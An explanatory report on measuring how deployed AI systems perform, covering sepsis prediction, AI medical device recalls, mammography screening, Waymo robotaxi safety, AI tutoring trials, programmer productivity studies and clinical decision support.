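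We can't tell from these cases how often tests miss faults, because the companies don't say how many changes they released or how many faults their tests stopped. A developer whose tests stop 97 of 100 faults and one whose tests stop 1 of 4 could each publish three postmortems, and readers couldn't tell from the count which had the better tests.

Developers also have more reason to explain a fault that angered users for weeks than one their monitoring caught within an hour. Users may therefore be the first to notice a much smaller share of all faults than of published ones. AI judges reading ChatGPT traffic have found faults that users seemed to overlook, but OpenAI's report doesn't compare how soon the judges and users found faults. Even when a developer acknowledges a fault, it may publish few details. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that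 two faults had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about 48 hours, but it did not publish what they were.

Developers could make the record more useful by publishing how many changes they release and, for each serious fault, whether tests, monitoring or users found it first.

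## What has tracking outcomes shown in medicine, driving and public services?

Narrow systems are easier to check than chat assistants, because hospitals eventually record who had sepsis, the police record crashes, and a benefits office can find out whether a claimant is a real person. These records also help explain why a system disappointed its users. A system that got worse will have better early results than later ones, while one that never suited the setting will have poor results from the first week. A system may also have performed as specified, but people used it for something its accuracy could not support. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and people often confuse them when describing well-known failures.

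### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' electronic records software. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The table below is based on the paper's published counts.

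| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis alert identified 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patients without an alert still had a 5% chance of sepsis. The alert was therefore useful only for the narrow range of actions that staff would take at a risk of about 12% but not at about 5%.

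The model did even worse when compared with ordinary practice, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learnt to predict the cases that clinicians recognised. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which he thought was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

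*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as an input. This can make a late alert look early. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. An evaluation that uses every score up to 2 p.m. would count this as a warning almost two hours ahead, although the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team avoided this by removing scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

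Some later accounts treat the case as an example of drift. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, write that the model's performance declined substantially over time and that it identified only 7% of the sepsis cases it was designed to detect. The Michigan results support neither statement. The team measured performance over a single period of about ten months and reported no earlier results for comparison. The 7% is the share of sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics and were flagged by the model. The data also end before COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot explain the poor results. On this evidence, the model did not suit the hospital's purpose to begin with.

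A silent run could have revealed this before nurses saw any alerts. With 300 sepsis cases, a hospital can measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about five percentage points, and Michigan had that many cases every five weeks or so. The hospital would have had to count only the scores that came before a clinician's first action, because the usual scoring method would have repeated Epic's mistake.

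How poorly the first version performed also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

### A better version with uneven results

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 visits to four US health systems, starting when each system began using it. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

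The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers then found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
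| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan needed a much lower threshold than Emory to catch 60% of its cases, so with Emory's threshold it would have missed more than 40%. The table also shows that prevalence alone is a limited guide to a tool's value. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because the model's specificity was much higher there. The researchers suspect that the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and sepsis often develops later.

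The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit without a blood count available, because the model cannot score them reliably. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, although many of these patients may have been so obviously ill that no alert was necessary.

Alerts in live use can also change the records used to judge them. The study's definition of sepsis requires staff to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help create the record that later confirms it, while successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which makes it less likely that alerts were creating many of the records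 that confirmed them.

A test without live alerts avoids that problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area while it ran silently. They used 31,951 stays from August to October 2024 and scored the model in two ways:

- **By patient.** For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For anyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay.
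- **By prediction.** Every hour, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The patient-level method is common in medical journals, but Tuttle and colleagues argue that it overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts about sepsis patients earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also usually leave within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alert about them. The prediction-level figures are closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience, although they depend on the time windows the researchers choose.

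Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can mute a later correct one. If a hospital tested the model without the mute and then turned the mute on, it would be using a different system from the one it tested.

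The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own records, which may partly explain its poor performance. At the four health systems that had adjusted it, the AUROC for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86. Even there, staff would have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time.

The second version is better, but Epic told the researchers that as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original and 95 used the new version.

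### What recalls and adverse-event reports can reveal

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs after development. A search of four databases found 18 studies that met the review's criteria, and only some of those followed a tool in live use. For most products, the public evidence consists of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises them, plus any later recalls and reports of harm.

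That evidence is already thin when devices are authorised. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found linked registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025. Three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which can miss a trial that began after authorisation.

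The often-quoted figure that 9% of devices have a surveillance plan, which Dolin and colleagues use in their case for formal monitoring, has a similar weakness. It comes from a 2024 review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices, which found that 62 summaries included a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, and the law requires it to report certain harms even without a plan. The figure is therefore good evidence that buyers can seldom see a plan, but weaker evidence that the other 91% of devices have none.

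Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices are uncommon, and a recall may mean only a correction to the software. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA records and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. Many of the 60 had several recalls, for a total of 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices on the 510(k) route. Such early recalls suggest faults that were present at release, since slow drift would take longer to appear. They do not prove it, because manufacturers may also look hardest for problems in the first year.

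AI medical devices may not be recalled more often than others. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, 5.8% had been recalled and 5.2% had reports of adverse events. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI cleared through the same route.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 903 devices authorised by August 2024, which bears on whether clinical studies before release would have prevented some of the recalls.

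| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and a recall for a faulty cable or battery is unrelated to whether anyone tested the AI on patients. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, much of the gap disappeared. Devices with missing information had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall than those with a study, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals were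 wide and overlapping.

Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. They adjusted for company type, clinical specialty and when the device was cleared, but not for whether the product included hardware. The two studies drew on largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Requiring a clinical study before release is sensible for other reasons, but these data can't establish how many recalls it would prevent.

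The type of fault may be more informative. In Ren and colleagues' data, usage problems were the type most often reported for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. This category covers uses that the manufacturer did not expect. An accuracy test on stored images would not detect these problems, because nobody has to operate the device during the test, but watching a few dozen nurses or radiologists use it on realistic cases might.

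Reports of harm should fill some of the gaps, but the FDA's system for collecting them suits AI badly. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and most concerned two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar. Babic and colleagues caution that these products are not necessarily worse than the rest, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

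The reports also left out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The database classed two reports as deaths, but in both cases the reporter did not attribute the death to the device.

The reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death. A model that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, or that was never accurate for one group of them, hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare error rates across many patients, as Michigan did with the sepsis model. A lack of reports about a device is therefore poor evidence that it works.

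### Breast screening, where the benefit held up

Breast screening with AI has much better evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive. Developers promised that AI would find at least as many cancers with less work, and researchers have now tested this claim in ordinary clinics and in a large randomised trial.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they had passed an image it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used it and 5.7 when they did not, or about 260 more cancers detected among the roughly 261,000 women screened with AI. They called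 back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without.

The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure and estimated that AI raised detection by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 31%. Several of them worked for Vara, which makes the software.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, so nobody chose which women had AI screening. In the AI group, the software rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower ratings, two read those with the highest, and all the radiologists could see the software's marks. An earlier report from the trial found that the AI group had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected than the group screened without AI.

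Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. If AI mainly added harmless cancers to the total, or if a single reader missed dangerous ones, this number would not improve. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

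| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the limit of 1.20 set in advance, so the trial established that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The evidence that AI saved work and raised detection is stronger, though a programme with different equipment or less experienced readers would need to check its own results.

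One difference from the sepsis model is that the researchers compared the tool with current practice from the start. They used biopsies and cancer registries to determine who had cancer, and interval cancers to find cases that both the software and the radiologists had missed. The first sepsis model was already in hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers made a comparable check.

### Driving within stated conditions

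A driverless car's operational design domain, the formal counterpart to a medical device's approved use, is the set of conditions in which its developer has designed it to drive itself. The definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. A domain might be mapped city streets in one metropolitan area, by day or night, except in snow. At the level of automation that robotaxis use, the car must detect when it is about to leave its domain and stop safely, because there is no driver to take over.

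A crash record also applies mainly to the conditions in which it was collected. An excellent record on dry city streets gives a company little evidence about how its cars would perform on icy motorways. A fair comparison with human drivers has to use the same kinds of road, since there are many more crashes per mile in city traffic than on motorways.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took all the miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Their benchmark came from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, with a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had:

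- 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians;
- 82% fewer that injured cyclists;
- 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions;
- 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

All the researchers worked for Waymo, and the figure for serious crashes is based on few events. The data cover too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

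Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used data from the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Part of that advantage might come from having new cars with modern safety equipment, but compared only with people driving recent models, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re and Waymo did the study together, so it is not fully independent either, but its results broadly agree with those based on police reports.

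Both comparisons cover driving before Waymo opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025. Motorways involve different driving conditions, so the earlier figures should not be used as evidence of how well the cars perform on those trips.

A fleet with a good crash record can still have a serious fault. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had finished installing by 17 November. The Austin district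 reported more illegal passes after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

Crash statistics could not reveal this fault because none of the reported passes had injured a child. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the district, rather than the company, compiled the count. Like other incident counts, it doesn't include the total number of encounters, and wrongly passing 19 buses out of 200 would be a far more serious fault than wrongly passing 19 out of 20,000.

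Stopped school buses are an ordinary part of the streets where Waymo offers rides, so the cars were being used within their domain, but the system was unsuited to this one situation. Closed-track and simulated tests with buses at different distances and angles and on different road layouts could have caught this before release. Repeating the tests for every new version would catch the fault if an update brought it back. Total miles driven are a poor substitute for such tests, because a car may drive for weeks in the school holidays without meeting a stopped bus.

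### California's frozen benefit claims

Public services keep records too, but often check them only after acting on a system's output. California's unemployment office, the Employment Development Department, received a surge in claims in 2020, some from organised criminals. The State Auditor estimated in January 2021 that the department had paid about $10.4 billion on claims that might be fraudulent. By then the department had hired Thomson Reuters to screen claims for signs of fraud.



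## Does using the tool improve people's results?

An accurate output helps only if someone does something better because of it. Even the correct sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan could change little, because doctors were already treating most of those patients.

Results from general-purpose assistants also depend on how well the user describes the problem and recognises the useful part of the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using its ordinary methods, such as a search engine. Users left out symptoms or overlooked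 the model's correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024.

Clinicians who use an AI tool may gain only part of its advantage in accuracy. Suppose clinicians correctly diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients and the tool correctly diagnoses 900. The tool is right in 140 of the 200 cases the clinicians get wrong, and wrong in 40 of the 800 they get right. If the clinicians accept the tool's diagnosis in half of these disagreements, they correct 70 mistakes and make 20 new ones, which brings them to 850 correct diagnoses. An accuracy test would show that the tool makes 100 more correct diagnoses than the clinicians do alone, but using it gives patients only 50 more.

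### How a trial isolates the effect

People who choose to use a tool usually differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, which is about the difference between the middle of the group and the 54th percentile. Keen pupils may practise more and also do better in tests, so the study can't establish that Goblins caused the difference. If researchers assign the tool at random, both groups should be about equally keen.

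Researchers often assign whole classes or clinics, because a teacher can't easily give half a class a different lesson. This costs precision, since pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of pupils, m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 1,763 pupils in 48 classes and a ρ of 0.15, the trial is about as informative as one that assigned 275 pupils individually.

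A hospital that intends to give every ward the tool can still run a trial by introducing it in stages, in random order. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 10% of patients deteriorate on every ward in January, and by March the rate is 7% on wards with the tool and 8% on those still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the whole three-point fall, although the rate also fell two points on wards without it. The weakness of this design is that it takes a long time. If the developer updates the model in February, for example, the last wards receive a different tool from the first.

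The meaning of a result depends on what the tool is compared with. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. Students with AI tutors and students with human tutors made equivalent gains. The group without tutoring shows whether tutoring helped at all, and the group with human tutors shows whether AI could replace them. A school that already has practice software would need a different comparison to find out whether the AI tutor is better.

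### Three AI tutors with different results

Three trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict one another. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, with pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland that draws on each course's materials.

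| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit assigned at random | 48 classes | 53 year groups | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
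| Use of the AI | 69% reached 12 hours | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
| Outcome | Specially written maths test | District's standard maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course, −0.29 SD overall |

In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and then the class discussed what they had learnt. A Google team ran the trial with Fab AI, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or very large. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, 1,423 pupils remained in the balanced panel, about four-fifths of those enrolled.

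Google equates the gain over eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because pupils in those countries usually progress slowly. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

The gain in Tennessee may have come entirely from practice on Khan Academy rather than from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week, and the trial measured the combined effect of the practice and the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor found similar gains, averaging 0.005 SD per hour and reaching 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical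 question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study. In the second year, the average gain among all pupils assigned to the programme was 0.084 SD. By then, about 40% of the treated group had left the remedial sessions, many because their scores had improved. Dividing 0.084 by the remaining 60% gives 0.14, the implied gain from a full year of taking part. This assumes that pupils who had left kept no benefit, so it may be too high. A district deciding whether to offer the programme needs the average over everyone assigned to it. Neither figure separates the tutor's effect from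 that of the rest of the programme.

The Maryland result is the hardest to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If that 15% accounted for the whole loss of 0.37 SD, each user would have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the group. A few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to have caused a drop that large.

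Something else must therefore explain most of the loss. Instructors with the assistant may have changed how they taught, or students may have relaxed because they knew help was available. Chance is also a plausible explanation. With 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average noticeably, and the estimate for all courses was not significant at the usual 5% level. Liu and colleagues also found that recorded participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts, fell by 0.90 SD, but this result has the same problem. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held back the wider release.

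### What could explain the difference?

Chance may also explain part of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. The two estimates differ by about 0.2 SD, and given their margins of error, a gap that large would arise about one time in nine even if the true effects were equal. This calculation ignores differences between the two tests, but it suggests that the gap is weak evidence for any theory of why the results differ.

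The comparison groups are another likely cause. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini. In Tennessee, the comparison pupils worked in groups of about four to eight with a specialist or teacher, and 14 of the 18 schools used practice software in at least some of those sessions. Even an excellent tutor would have had less room to improve on that teaching. The Sierra Leone trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets, the pair work or the lesson plan. Google calls the intervention an integrated approach rather than a technological fix.

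How people used the tools probably matters too. The Sierra Leonean teachers built Gemini into lessons, and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. In Maryland, instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two ended the semester with it on. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. Students given a version restricted to tutoring-style guidance did not do worse in those exams.

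Putting the tutor in front of pupils doesn't seem to be enough. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and the share of sessions in which Tennessee pupils sent a message did not detectably change. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results when AI help was built into a routine that required pupils to master each exercise. Those gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the pupils had practised.

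A stronger model could also explain some of the Sierra Leone result. Pupils there used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, while Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, a much older model. But the model's quality can't explain why most Maryland students never opened the assistant.

The level of education is a poor explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed their own AI tools. It measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI. The Maryland study used final grades, which also depend on coursework and on who marks the work.

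The trials found different patterns in who benefits. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD of initial ability. If the average effect applies to an average pupil, one who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The Tennessee trial detected no differences between groups of pupils, though it could have missed moderate ones. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. A school that hopes to help its weakest pupils should check their results separately.

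The three trials are weaker evidence of a contradiction than their headline figures suggest. The Sierra Leone trial supports using Gemini in lessons that a teacher has planned around it, in schools with few alternatives. The Tennessee trial supports structured practice. The Maryland trial is good evidence that students may ignore an optional assistant, but poor evidence that using one lowers grades.

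### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Tests can show whether students learnt anything, but workers often judge a tool by how it feels to use. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

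That result covers early-2025 tools and a small group of experts working on code they already knew, so it isn't evidence of what coding agents do now. The gap between how fast people feel they work and their measured speed may persist even as the tools change, because waiting for an AI system takes less effort than writing code, and people may mistake ease for speed.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the results unreliable because the experiment lost many of the cases where AI helps most.

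Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI shortens 30 of them by 60% and the other 70 by 5%. AI then saves about 22% of the programmer's time, but if the programmer submits only those 70 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Because such selection can hide savings, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but treats its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

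Time also became hard to record, because programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of the programmer's attention, a trial could reasonably count either the hour or the ten minutes. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none, but that would make recruitment even harder.

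Even a perfect measurement of speed may not show how much value people gain. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that wouldn't have been worth building without it. Comparing the time it took with the time it would have taken without AI would show a huge speed-up, but the dashboard may be worth little. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked both how much more value they created with AI and how long their tasks would have taken without it. The answers are self-reports, which METR's own 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

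### Clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI Consult, an assistant that gives clinicians feedback without being asked. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, ran the test with OpenAI. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes at set points during a visit. It showed green when it found no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at. This design avoids the problem in Tennessee, where pupils had to ask for help just when they were confused.

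The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool, AI Consult, with colleagues who did not. Doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 25 of every 100 visits, those with it would make them in about 21.

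Penda also had to persuade staff to act on the warnings. Managers coached clinicians and tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which fell from over a third to about a fifth. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see a smaller benefit.

The evidence that patients did better is weaker. About 4% of patients in each group later reported that they did not feel better, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the study would have needed many more patients to detect a modest improvement. The reviewers judged care from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to record more of what they asked and did could reduce the errors reviewers see by more than it improves care.

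*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only sound advice, even though all 44 had been trained to use AI critically. Real advice would rarely be wrong in half of all cases, but the trial indicates that training alone doesn't stop people from following bad advice. The Penda figures already include the effect of any such mistakes.

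### An office assistant, task by task

A general-purpose assistant can help with one part of a job and hinder another. For three months in late 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave about 1,000 staff, mostly volunteers, access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to programs such as Word and Excel. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) used surveys, diaries, and sessions in which observers compared users and non-users on the same tasks.

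| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About 7 minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

Staff reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but observers found that Copilot users were slower at this task. METR found the same kind of gap among programmers. The observed sessions involved few people, and Copilot was not assigned at random, so the table is better evidence that results vary by task than of the exact size of the differences.

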